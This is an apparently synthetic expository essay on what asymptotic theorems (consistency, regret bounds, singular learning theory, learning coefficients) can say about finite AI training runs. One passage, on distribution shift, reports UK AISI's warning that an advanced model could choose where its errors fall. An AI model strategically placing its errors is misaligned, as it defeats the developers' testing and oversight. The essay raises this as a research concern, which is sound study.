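# Asymptotic theorems in AI alignment and what they say about finite training runs

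## What a limit theorem says about a finite training run

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Some of this research is experimental and some is mathematical. Much of the mathematics comes from older subjects, including statistics, computability theory, and learning theory, which studies when success on past data carries over to new data. Many theorems in these subjects are asymptotic results, also called limit results, which describe what happens as some quantity, such as data, time or computing power, goes to infinity.

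Real AI systems come from finite training runs. The developer picks an architecture, which is in effect a formula with a huge number of adjustable values called parameters, and sets the parameters to random starting values. Gradient descent then adjusts them in steps. At each step the computer scores the model's errors on a batch of examples, works out which small changes to the parameters would lower that score, called the loss, and makes them. After some number of steps the developer stops. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a page from the research agenda of the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the scale at millions of steps, billions of parameters and trillions of tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. No run reaches the limit that an asymptotic theorem describes, which raises the question of what we can learn from such a theorem about the model at the end of a run.

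### Prior, posterior, realizability and regret

Many of the borrowed theorems concern an idealized Bayesian learner rather than gradient descent. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about where its data come from and gives each hypothesis $h$ a probability, the prior $P(h)$. When data $D$ arrive, it revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

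The revised probabilities are called the posterior. Suppose the learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that a coin is fair and that it has two heads. After five heads in a row, the posterior for the two-headed coin is 32/33, or about 97%.

Now suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. The first tail rules out the two-headed hypothesis, and from then on the learner is certain that the coin is fair, however many more tosses it sees, because it has no other hypothesis. The realizability assumption excludes cases like this by requiring that the true source of the data be among the learner's hypotheses.

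For a learner that acts, regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy (rule for choosing actions) in some reference class. If the regret after $T$ steps is at most $2\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per step is at most 0.2 after a hundred steps and 0.002 after a million, and it goes to zero in the limit.

### Consistency and the finite prefix

The model case of a limit result is consistency. An estimator $T_n$ is a rule that turns $n$ observations into a guess at an unknown quantity $\theta$. It is consistent if, for every possible true value of $\theta$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$,

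$$\lim_{n \to \infty} P_\theta\big(|T_n - \theta| > \varepsilon\big) = 0.$$

An estimator is consistent if, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and any failure probability $\delta$, there is some $N$ such that with $N$ or more observations, the probability that the estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is below $\delta$. The average of repeated noisy measurements is the standard example. The definition requires that $N$ exist but doesn't limit how large it can be.

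A consistent estimator can still be useless on a finite training set. Suppose $T_n$ is consistent, and let $S_n$ return 42 when $n$ is below $10^{15}$ and equal $T_n$ otherwise. $S_n$ is also consistent, because the two estimators are identical from $10^{15}$ onward and a limit does not depend on earlier terms. But large language models are trained on trillions of tokens, around $10^{12}$ or $10^{13}$, so $S_n$ would return 42 even when given the whole training set. *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT* (Geyer, 2012) gives the same construction with a cutoff of $10^{10}$ to explain the statistician Lucien Le Cam's remark that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n".

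Conversely, an estimator that equals $T_n$ for sample sizes up to $10^{15}$ and returns 42 after that is inconsistent, yet it matches $T_n$ at every sample size a user would reach. So a limit statement alone doesn't constrain any finite run, whether it is offered as assurance that a method will work or as proof that it can't.

In defense of limit theorems, nobody proposes estimators like these, and statisticians use the theorems all the time, mostly with good results. Geyer treats asymptotics as a heuristic. The theory suggests a procedure, and simulation then shows whether the procedure works at the actual sample size. He reports a genetics example with 500 individuals in which simulation exposed a bias that the limit theory had missed. Simulation also showed that the bias was gone with 2,000 individuals. But this check requires many repetitions at the actual size. A developer who can afford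 only one run at the largest scale can repeat smaller runs, but then has to argue that their results carry over to the large run, which is the step in doubt.

Whoever states a limit theorem also chooses what goes to infinity. *Nine and sixty ways* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, points out that actual data come with a single $n$, and that the limit is relevant only if the infinite sequence is chosen sensibly. A theorem that holds a network's size fixed while the data grow describes a different limit from one in which both grow together, and developers who enlarge both are not approaching the fixed-size limit.

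### What turns a limit into a constraint

To say something about a particular run, a theorem needs a rate (how fast the error shrinks), explicit constants, and premises that hold for the system in question. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, has the first two. For $n$ independent observations between 0 and 1 from the same source, with true mean $\mu$ and sample average $\bar{X}_n$,

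$$P\big(|\bar{X}_n - \mu| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a failure probability of one in a thousand, the inequality gives $n = 38{,}005$. This is a finite-sample bound that anyone with 38,005 observations can use, provided the observations are independent. They aren't independent if they include many copies of the same few documents.

A convergence rate bounds the error of a finite run only if its constants are known. If the error is at most $C/\sqrt{n}$ and $C = 1$, then $10^{12}$ observations bring it down to at most one in a million. If $C = 10^9$, the same data give a bound of 1,000. For an error that cannot exceed 1, that bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out. The usual shorthand "the error is $O(1/\sqrt{n})$" leaves $C$ unspecified, so it is also an asymptotic statement. If it holds for $T_n$, it also holds for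 an estimator that returns 42 up to some fixed sample size and $T_n$ after that.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system whose core, the Predictor, learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements about the world, with no reward for the effects of its answers. The paper's accuracy claims are asymptotic in data and compute. One proposition, for example, is that for any small tolerance there exists a training time at which the Predictor is rarely confident where the posterior is not. The proposition gives no value for that time, and its proof relies on the assumption that the Predictor converges to the posterior.

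Their safety theorem has a different form. It holds at every training step $t$:

$$P(\text{the Predictor at step } t \text{ is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any one level of loss before training starts, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The bound doesn't require anything to go to infinity, but it depends on these two constants, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither is directly computable in practice. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion, a $C_{\text{bad}}$ of a thousand would give a bound of one in a million, and a $C_{\text{bad}}$ of a billion would give a bound of 1. To illustrate the scale, they imagine a harm that needs 10,000 separate misjudgments, each present in 1% of Predictors. The share of Predictors that make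 all of them is $10^{-20000}$ if the misjudgments are independent, but still 1% if a single flaw causes them all. They offer the tiny figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. The theorem has the right form to constrain a real run, but somebody must first be able to defend numbers for the two constants.

### Pointwise and uniform, eventually and always

A convergence theorem can hold for each case separately without holding for all cases at once. Suppose a lottery ticket pays $1/p$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. Its average payout is 1 whatever $p$ is, and for each $p$ the sample average converges to 1, which is pointwise convergence. Yet if $p$ is one in a hundred million, someone who buys 38,005 tickets has a 99.96% chance of winning nothing and estimating the average payout at 0. No number of tickets is enough for every $p$. For observations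 between 0 and 1, however, 38,005 is enough whatever the distribution, and the convergence is uniform. *Asymptotically we Will all be Dead*, a blog post on the law of large numbers, points out that the sample size needed for the theorem depends on the distribution one is trying to learn about.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) studies a form of training that multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the answer's reward and a smaller $\lambda$ gives the reward more influence. It proves that an estimator of the resulting gain in reward is consistent, provided certain expectations are finite. The theorem's premises all hold when, for example, one answer in a million earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and $\lambda = 0.05$. Since $e^{20}$ is about 485 million, the trained model gives the rare answer 99.8% of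 the time, and the true gain is close to 1. If the estimator uses the base model's answers, as the form of the premises suggests, a thousand samples will miss the rare answer 99.9% of the time, and the estimated gain will then be 0.

A similar problem arises with guarantees about behavior over time. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, independently of its other steps. Those probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the agent makes only finitely many mistakes and is harmless from some point on. But it has a 50% chance of a mistake at the first step and a 71% chance of at least one in its lifetime. Suppose a second agent errs with probability one in a million at every step, also independently. It is almost certainly safe at any given step, but with probability 1 it never stops making mistakes, and over a million steps it has a 63% chance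 of at least one. Neither "eventually safe with probability 1" nor "safe with high probability at every step" bounds the chance of a mistake over an agent's working life, which is the relevant quantity when a mistake is irreversible.

Designers cannot ask for the probability of failure to be exactly zero. *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a post about agents that learn human values from observation, notes that cosmic rays could in principle flip exactly the bits of memory that would persuade such an agent of something terrible. The post treats this as a risk worth taking and asks what designers should aim for instead of zero risk. A commenter suggests a probably approximately correct (PAC) type of bound, which guarantees that by a stated time the agent is within a stated distance of the best behavior, except with a stated small probability.

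### Four gaps between theorem and run

Even a theorem with a convergence rate and constants may not support conclusions about a given training run. This can happen in four ways, which call for different remedies.

The most obvious way a finite run can fall short of a theorem's limit is by having fewer examples than the theorem requires. A run can also have enough data but too little compute. Suppose a learner chooses among all settings of 1,000 on-off switches, about $10^{301}$ hypotheses, one of which is exactly right. A textbook bound shows that any setting that fits some 70,000 random examples will, with 99.9% probability, err on at most 1% of new ones. That many examples are easy to collect, but finding the right setting by trying settings one at a time is physically impossible. Bengio and colleagues distinguish data from compute in their notation. More data brings the exact posterior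 closer to its own limit, while more compute brings the trained network closer to the exact posterior.

A third gap, which extra data and hardware do not close, arises when the theorem is about a different learner from the one being trained. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves a finite-sample guarantee for training in which a language model learns from its own judgments of its answers, but the proof covers a linear model. Actual language models are Transformers, which are non-linear and far more complicated, and the paper describes a full theory for them as a major open problem. Proofs about games have the same gap. Some oversight schemes train AI systems in a game whose equilibrium is honest behavior, and UK AISI notes that the guarantee holds only if training converges closely enough to the equilibrium.

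The last gap is that ordinary PAC bounds assume new examples come from the same source as the training examples, which is rarely true in deployment. An error rate of one in a million produces about a thousand errors over a billion queries. If these fall at random, most will probably be on unimportant questions, but UK AISI warned in a 2025 account of its alignment team's agenda that a sufficiently advanced model could choose where its errors fall. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) tries to extend the PAC framework to many proxies for the intended goal, each with its own loss and distribution of examples, and to work out how many proxies a learner must see to do well on the rest. The answer depends, as the paper acknowledges, on assumptions that connect the observed proxies to the unobserved ones, so the approach still needs a distribution assumption, but about proxies rather than examples.

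### Why alignment researchers borrow the theorems anyway

One reason to rely on theory is that the systems of most concern are not available for testing. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) argues that because AI agents capable of collaborating with people on all kinds of tasks do not yet exist, theory has to establish what the guarantees are and when they hold. UK AISI's alignment team expects that experiments on current models may be too weak to justify trust in later ones, and that full formal verification may be too hard. It hopes to find a middle option that combines proofs that a training process meets a specification if it gets enough resources with separate evidence that the process really converges. The team says it is far from having such a safety case.

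Another reason is that a limit result can show that a goal makes sense. The Alignment Forum reference page *unbounded analysis* uses chess as its example. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal line of play. No computer could run it, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat the world champion. But Shannon had already shown what the task was. Someone who cannot solve a problem with unlimited computing power cannot solve it with less. The page also acknowledges that mistakes are more likely to survive because nobody can run the code.

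Some theorists go further and treat good behavior in the limit as a minimum standard. One commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, a post about a mathematician who works on such guarantees, claims that any reasonable algorithm for learning from reward must have vanishing regret under some natural prior. This is too strong as a logical claim, since the estimator that goes wrong only after $10^{15}$ observations fails the standard but harms nobody. The standard is still a sensible filter on rules that people would actually write down, because a natural rule that fails in the limit usually has a fault that shows up earlier. The commenter concedes that nobody yet knows the right prior or the convergence rate for deep networks.

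Negative results may carry over to real systems better than positive ones do. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* proves a lower bound on the communication that a group of agents, humans included, needs to reach approximate agreement on a list of objectives. Once the list or the group is large enough, no amount of computing power or rationality can overcome this bound. In a talk on this work, Nayebi offers the working rule that anything already inefficient for ideally capable agents should be avoided in practice, where the agents will be less capable. The inference is sound as long as the real agents face the same problem as the ideal ones. The lower bound doesn't apply to a deployed system that can be safe without agreement on the whole list.

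## Large-sample posteriors and singular learning theory

A Bayesian learner with enough data usually ends up with a posterior concentrated on the truth. Statisticians proved the main theorems about this in the twentieth century, for models in which different parameter values always give different predictions. In neural networks, different parameter values can give the same predictions, and the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has spent more than two decades working out what replaces the classical results. His work, called singular learning theory, is now the basis of a research program in AI alignment. In all of these theorems, the number of training examples $n$ goes to infinity while the model stays the same size. People accept the proofs but disagree about whether the leading terms describe a network trained on the amount of data actually available.

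### What happens to the posterior in the limit

The most general result is Joseph Doob's theorem of 1949. Suppose different values of a parameter $\theta$ give different distributions of data. Then the posterior probability of any neighborhood of the true value $\theta_0$ goes to 1 as data come in, for every $\theta_0$ outside some set with prior probability zero. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it doesn't apply to a learner whose hypotheses exclude the truth, like the one that considered only fair and two-headed coins.

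A prior that leaves nothing out fixes this for coins and dice, but it can fail when the model is rich enough to fit distributions of any shape. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman published a counterexample in 1986 for an ordinary problem, estimating the center $\theta$ of measurements with symmetric noise. Their learner has a normal prior for the center and a Dirichlet process prior for the shape of the noise. A Dirichlet process is a standard prior over whole distributions, and theirs is built around the Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with very heavy tails. The prior gives positive probability to every neighborhood of every symmetric noise distribution.

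In the long run, though, this learner scores a candidate center almost as if the noise were Cauchy, which means that it looks for the $\theta$ with the smallest average of $\log(1+(x-\theta)^2)$. Suppose the true center is 0 and the noise falls in two narrow bumps around $-3$ and $3$. The average is then close to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big[(1+(3-\theta)^2)(1+(3+\theta)^2)\big],$$

which is smallest at $\theta = \pm\sqrt{8}$, or about $\pm 2.83$. As $n$ grows, the learner becomes nearly certain that the center is close to 2.83, or nearly certain that it is close to $-2.83$, and it keeps switching between the two forever.

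In 1965, Lorraine Schwartz had already found a condition that rules this out. The prior must give positive probability to hypotheses that are close to the truth in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the expected extra log loss from predicting with the hypothesis instead of the true distribution. Diaconis and Freedman's prior fails the condition because a Dirichlet process generates only discrete distributions, which are infinitely far in KL divergence from any smooth one. A network of fixed size with a smooth prior will normally meet the condition if one of its parameter settings matches the truth, so the counterexample mainly concerns models that can grow without limit.

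The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes the posterior's shape and how fast it narrows as the number of observations $n$ grows. It applies to smooth models with a fixed number $d$ of parameters, provided that different parameter values give different predictions and the prior density is positive around the true value. Under these conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centered on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with a width proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a coin that lands heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses, the normal approximation for the probability of heads has mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.0145.

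The prior has no effect on this limit, but it can affect estimates for a long time. Suppose one learner starts with a uniform prior and another starts out strongly favoring a fair coin, as if it had already seen 1,000 heads and 1,000 tails. After 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, their posterior means are 0.70 and 0.57. If 70% of tosses continue to land heads, the means after a million tosses are 0.7000 and 0.6996. The theorem applies to both learners but doesn't give the number of tosses either needs to get close to the limit.

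### The Bayesian information criterion and why it fails for networks

The same approximation gives a way to compare models. Write $L_n(w)$ for the average log loss of a parameter setting $w$ on the $n$ examples, and $\varphi(w)$ for the prior density. The probability that a Bayesian model gives to the data is an average over its parameter settings, and the free energy is minus the logarithm of that average:

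$$F_n = -\log \int e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

Lower is better. If one model's free energy is lower than another's by 10, it gave the data about 22,000 times as much probability.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey written for mathematicians, outlines the classical calculation. If there is a single best setting $\hat w$ and the loss curves upward from it in every direction, then for large $n$ nearly all of the integral comes from a small region around $\hat w$ where the loss looks like a bowl. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives there. The integral is then a Gaussian one, with the value

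$$e^{-nL_n(\hat w)}\,\varphi(\hat w)\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^{d/2}(\det H)^{-1/2}.$$

Taking minus the logarithm gives

$$F_n \approx nL_n(\hat w) + \frac{d}{2}\log n + \Big[\tfrac12\log\det H - \tfrac d2\log 2\pi - \log\varphi(\hat w)\Big].$$

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, keeps the first two terms (doubled, by convention) and drops the bracket because it doesn't grow with $n$. The term $\frac d2\log n$ is a penalty for complexity. The data narrow each parameter to a range of about $1/\sqrt n$, and the smaller the share of the prior inside that range, the higher the free energy. With a million examples, each parameter adds about 6.9 to the free energy through this term, so an extra parameter lowers the total only if it reduces the average loss by more than about 0.000007.

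The calculation breaks down for neural networks because their parameters are not identifiable, meaning that different settings can compute the same function. For example, one common type of artificial neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights does not change what the network computes. If its outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can have any value. The best settings therefore form curves and surfaces along which the loss is flat. In a flat direction the loss has no bowl shape, so $\det H$ is zero and the bracket that BIC drops is minus infinity. Statisticians call such models singular.

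### Watanabe's formula

When the loss has a flat direction, more of the parameter space predicts well. Suppose two models each have two parameters, $a$ and $b$, between $-1$ and $1$. The first model's excess loss over its best setting is $a^2+b^2$, which is bowl-shaped, and the second's is $a^2b^2$, which is zero along both axes. The share of settings with an excess loss below $10^{-6}$ is about 0.00008% for the first model and 0.79% for the second, about 10,000 times as much. Lowering that threshold by a factor of 100 reduces the first model's share by a factor of 100, but the second's by a factor of only about 8.

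The learning coefficient measures how fast this share shrinks. Let $K(w)$ be the KL divergence between the truth and the predictions of setting $w$, and let $v(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of the settings with $K(w)\le\varepsilon$. For models that meet Watanabe's conditions,

$$v(\varepsilon) \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)^{m-1} \quad\text{as } \varepsilon\to 0.$$

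The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. The whole number $m$, between 1 and $d$, is its multiplicity, and $c$ is a constant. In the ordinary case $\lambda = d/2$ and $m=1$, so the bowl with two parameters has $\lambda = 1$. The loss $a^2b^2$ has $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m=2$. As *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) explains, $\lambda$ depends on the model, the true distribution and the prior, so the same network can have different coefficients on different tasks.

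Watanabe's theorem puts this exponent in the place of $d/2$:

$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1)$$

Here $w_0$ is a best possible parameter setting and $L_n(w_0)$ is its average loss on the training examples. The last term, $O_p(1)$, is a random remainder that stays within some fixed range with high probability as $n$ grows, but the theorem does not specify how wide that range is. The theorem holds if the examples are independent draws from one source, some parameter setting matches that source exactly (realizability), $K$ is analytic (locally equal to a power series), and the loss meets a mild condition on its variance. For sequence models, *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) treats each pair of a context and its continuation as one independent example. Counted this way, a trillion tokens cut into sequences of a thousand make $n$ equal to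 a billion.

The Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on a fresh example is $\lambda/n$, plus a remainder that shrinks faster than $1/n$. For a regular model with a billion parameters and a billion examples, the leading term is 0.5. If the model is singular and $\lambda$ is only a million, it is 0.001. The theory therefore allows for huge networks that don't overfit, with a small $\lambda$ playing the role that a small parameter count plays in BIC.

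### Estimating the learning coefficient

For small models, mathematicians can calculate $\lambda$ with methods from algebraic geometry. For large ones they estimate it by sampling. The method multiplies the log loss by a factor $\beta$ below 1, which flattens the posterior, and draws parameter settings from the result. With $\beta = 1/\log n$, Watanabe showed that the average of $nL_n$ over these settings exceeds its minimum by $\lambda\log n$ to leading order, which suggests the estimate

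$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\beta[nL_n(w)] - nL_n(w^*)}{\log n}.$$

For a million examples, $\beta$ is about 0.07. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced a version for a single trained network. It treats the trained parameters $w^*$ as the minimum and samples only near them, so the result describes the solution that training found rather than the best one overall. Levine explains that in practice the sampler is gradient descent with random noise added at each step.

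These estimates depend on how the researcher tunes the sampler. In the toy network described below, some very degenerate solutions received negative estimates at the standard step size, although a learning coefficient cannot be negative. The estimates still ranked the solutions in the right order. $\hat\lambda$ can also differ from the theorem's $\lambda$ because, at finite $n$, the sampler explores parameter settings whose excess loss is small but not infinitesimal. $\hat\lambda$ therefore reflects how volume shrinks at that scale, and it equals $\lambda$ only if the shrinkage has already reached its limiting form.

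### When a worse fit has the lower free energy

The free energy formula also applies to separate regions of one network's parameter space. Suppose a network has two kinds of solution, A and B. B's average loss is lower by 0.001, but its learning coefficient is higher by 5. By the two leading terms, A has the lower free energy, and so most of the posterior probability, for as long as

$$0.001\,n < 5\log n.$$

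The posterior favors A until $n$ is near 54,500, and B after that. Nearly all of its mass is on A with 10,000 examples and on B with a million.

If the omitted terms add up to a constant of 50 in A's favor, the switch moves to about 107,900 examples. At 54,500, where the leading terms tie, the odds in favor of A are $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$ to one. If the constant favors B instead, B has the lower free energy at every sample size, so there is no switch. The theorem holds in each case, since B wins in the limit.

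A constant of 50 isn't large for a neural network. With a standard normal prior, a setting $w$ adds half the sum of its squared weights, $\frac12\|w\|^2$, to the free energy. In a network with a million weights, the prior alone would favor A by 50 if B's squared weights were 0.0001 larger on average.

### What alignment researchers draw from it

The host of AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) introduces the theory as broad enough to cover deep neural networks. Murfet, the guest, is a mathematician who co-wrote much of the alignment work in this area. Jesse Hoogland, another advocate, works at Timaeus, a research organization that applies the theory to AI safety. His *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) compares today's developers to the builders of early steam engines, who needed a science of their machines to prevent disasters.

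*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument in full. Most current alignment techniques, such as fine-tuning a model on chosen examples or on human ratings, work by changing the data the model trains on. The data shape the algorithms that form inside the network, and those algorithms determine what the network does in situations that training didn't cover. Two networks with the same training loss can have different algorithms, and tests on familiar kinds of examples won't tell them apart. The paper therefore concludes that developers need to understand how data lead to internal structure.

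Their technical example is a posterior that switches from solution A to solution B as the number of training examples $n$ grows. Let A be a crude shortcut that matches the developers' wishes on most training examples, and let B be the behavior they intended. Human values are complicated, so B may well have the higher learning coefficient. Even if B is the best solution on the training data, the posterior may then concentrate on A until $n$ is large enough. It moves to B in the limit, so the danger is that a finite training run uses too little data to reach the switch.

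This is an unusual way to use a limit theorem, because the conclusion of interest is about finite $n$ and the theorem guarantees only what happens as $n \to \infty$. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues state that they assume the lower-order terms of the two solutions cancel. Without that assumption, the example still shows that a Bayesian learner could settle on a shortcut despite perfectly specified data, but not when this would happen or whether it would happen in a given system. The theory also doesn't imply that simple solutions are bad. As Levine notes, a small $\lambda$ doesn't indicate whether a solution is the intended behavior or a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

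Researchers have also used the theory to look for phases in learning. They found that small language models first learn to predict a word from the one before it, then learn longer word sequences, and later learn to copy patterns from earlier in the text. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also describe transformers trained on regression problems, which first approached a general solution with a low estimated coefficient and then moved to memorized answers with a higher one. Levine reports that estimated coefficients tend to jump at such transitions, but that the evidence so far is preliminary and comes from relatively small networks. These observations fit the theory but do not test Watanabe's theorem directly, because all of the networks learned by gradient descent rather than Bayesian updating.

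### Does the theory explain generalization?

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. One premise was that the theory abstracts away from the prior and the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each setting of the weights. On this view, a network generalizes well because its architecture makes useful functions easy to express, so a theory that leaves out the architecture can't explain why the network generalizes well.

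*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* describes a Bayesian learner that fits polynomials of degree four using 15 parameters. Such a polynomial has only five coefficients, so the learner has more parameters than it needs, and its loss is analytic, so Watanabe's theorem applies. But solutions with a small learning coefficient needn't be simple in any ordinary sense. For example, the two-parameter model $f(x) = (1-a^2b^2)\,x^4$ represents the zero function when $ab$ is 1 or $-1$, and $x^4$ when $a$ or $b$ is zero. The learning coefficient is $1/2$ if the truth is the zero function and $1/4$ if it is $x^4$. By this measure $x^4$ is simpler than the zero function, purely because of how the formula uses $a$ and $b$.

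In a comment on the post, Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that the learning coefficient depends on the true distribution, the prior and the parameter-function map, so odd results from an odd map show that the theory takes the map into account. He also pointed to the $\lambda/n$ formula as a real statement about generalization, though it applies to Bayesian learners rather than to networks as people usually train them.

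Foré is right about the map, but Skalse has a stronger case about the prior. Any smooth prior that is positive everywhere gives the same $\lambda$, so the choice among such priors affects only the constant. That is harmless in the limit, but at finite $n$ the constant can decide which solution gets the most posterior weight. The theorem also takes $\lambda$ as given, even though $\lambda$ depends on the map. It therefore doesn't explain why the architectures in use give small coefficients to the functions people want to learn, and that explanation is most of what Skalse was asking for.

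Skeptics also object that good generalization from unlimited data is easy to prove. If a learner picks the hypothesis with the fewest training errors from a class of finite VC dimension (the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way), its error approaches the best in the class as data grow. This holds even for classes that nobody would use in practice. Watanabe's formula is more specific, since $\lambda/n$ gives both the rate and the leading constant, but it doesn't give a sample size beyond which the remainder is negligible.

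### High dimension and near-singularities

Another line of criticism accepts the theory as an account of Bayesian learning but disputes the range of $n$ in which it holds. For a fixed network, task and loss, Watanabe's expansion is accurate once $n$ is large enough. But the size of the remainder can depend on the number of parameters, in the worst case exponentially, and modern networks have billions. The leading terms may therefore dominate only when $n$ is far larger than any dataset. The worst case may not occur in practice, as often happens in physics, but showing this requires more than the theorem.

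A model that we can solve exactly makes the point without any exponentials. Suppose a network has a billion parameters with independent standard normal priors, and the excess loss is

$$K(w) = \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{w_i^2}{i^2},$$

so that the first parameters matter a lot and the later ones hardly at all. Leaving out the noise in the data, the complexity part of the free energy is exactly

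$$\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\Big(1+\frac{n}{i^2}\Big).$$

For $n=10^{12}$ this comes to about 1.6 million. The model's learning coefficient is half a billion, so $\lambda\log n$ is about 14 billion, too high by a factor of almost 9,000. It also grows too slowly, rising by only 5% when four times as much data doubles the true value. Even with a thousand examples per parameter, the data determine only the first million or so parameters. The formula becomes accurate once $n$ is far above $10^{18}$.

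The other premise concerns the singularities. The theorem uses the exact shape of the loss with unlimited data, which small imperfections change. Suppose the ideal loss for some task is $w^4$, with a learning coefficient of $1/4$, but the network can only approximate the ideal solution, so the actual loss is $w^4 + 10^{-6}w^2$. Very close to zero the second term is larger, so the true coefficient is $1/2$, as in any ordinary one-parameter model. The difference shows only when the posterior is narrower than about 0.001, which takes on the order of $10^{12}$ examples. A learner with a billion examples behaves as if the coefficient were $1/4$.

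A defender can say that the singular picture was useful at every practical sample size. But Watanabe's theorem gives $1/2$ when applied to the actual loss, so its proof doesn't support the singular picture here. That support has to come from a measurement at the relevant scale, or from a separate argument that the approximation is good there.

Critics have two worked examples of learning problems that singularities seem to describe incorrectly. One is modular addition, in which a network learns to add numbers on a clock face. One can analyze the Bayesian version with mean-field theory, a method from physics for systems with many similar parts. To a first approximation, each neuron's weights are an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and the output is nearly right because the neurons' errors average out. The free energy then depends mainly on the number of neurons times a quantity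 that must be computed numerically. No single singularity controls the free energy, and in an idealized version this holds until $n$ is exponential in the number of neurons.

In the other example, a learner approximates a large matrix as a product of two smaller ones, as developers do to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. The difficulty depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions. The theory makes a definite prediction when some of these values are exactly zero and the rest are well away from zero. In trained networks, they tend to decline gradually, roughly as a power of their rank. No gap separates the large values from the negligible ones, and a calculation that imposes one gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong. This example is more worrying for the theory's practical use than the modular addition example,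 because gradual decline is common in trained networks and modular addition is a special task.

Some theorists prefer to let the network's width go to infinity instead, since large networks are wide. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* follows earlier skepticism about strong claims for a theory of deep learning, and reports finding parts of the work on infinite width and depth much more interesting than expected. This limit also differs from finite networks, but it doesn't treat a billion parameters as a small fixed number.

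### Testing the formula at a few hundred examples

Defenders answer that asymptotic expansions always work this way. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes the free energy formula as a far-reaching generalization of the Laplace approximation, the method behind BIC, which people across science use at finite $n$ without a proof that $n$ is large enough. No theorem rules out the lower-order terms being larger in a given case, so one has to check. Critics agree, and add that one can also check without experiments, for example by estimating the neglected terms or solving special cases exactly. Many of them expect large networks to generalize well long before the leading terms dominate, in which case the leading terms can't explain that generalization.

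*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) tested the formula in a network small enough for exact calculation. The network compresses six input features into two hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. It has 18 parameters, and each feature corresponds to an arrow in the plane. In good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon, such as a pentagon, which leaves out one feature, or a hexagon, which represents all six.

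| Solution | Loss | Learning coefficient | Constant from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.62 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

BIC would charge 9, half the number of parameters, for both. Chen and colleagues derived the coefficients in the table by theory and took the constant to be $\frac12\|w\|^2$, from a standard normal prior. The switch from pentagon to hexagon should then come where

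$$0.02055\,n = 1.5\log n + 2.75,$$

which gives $n = 601$.

They sampled the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through parameter space that visits settings in proportion to their posterior probability. For each sample size they generated ten datasets, and for each dataset they ran six chains of 5,000 steps, keeping every tenth step. They sorted the sampled settings by the shape their arrows formed. Hexagons became more common than pentagons between 600 and 700 examples.

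This is a good result for the theory at a modest sample size. It also shows that the omitted terms matter. Without the constant, the same equation puts the switch at about 445, well short of where it happened. At 601 examples, the constant is more than a quarter of the size of the $\lambda$ term. The constant is also incomplete. Chen and colleagues write that the constant-order terms are not well understood, and they assume that the prior contributes most. In the Gaussian calculation behind BIC, every direction that the data pin down also contributes $-\frac12\log 2\pi$. The hexagon has three more such directions than the pentagon, which adds $-2.76$, enough to cancel the constant they used. The curvature of the loss and the volume of the flat directions contribute too, so part of the agreement may come from terms they left out that offset one another.

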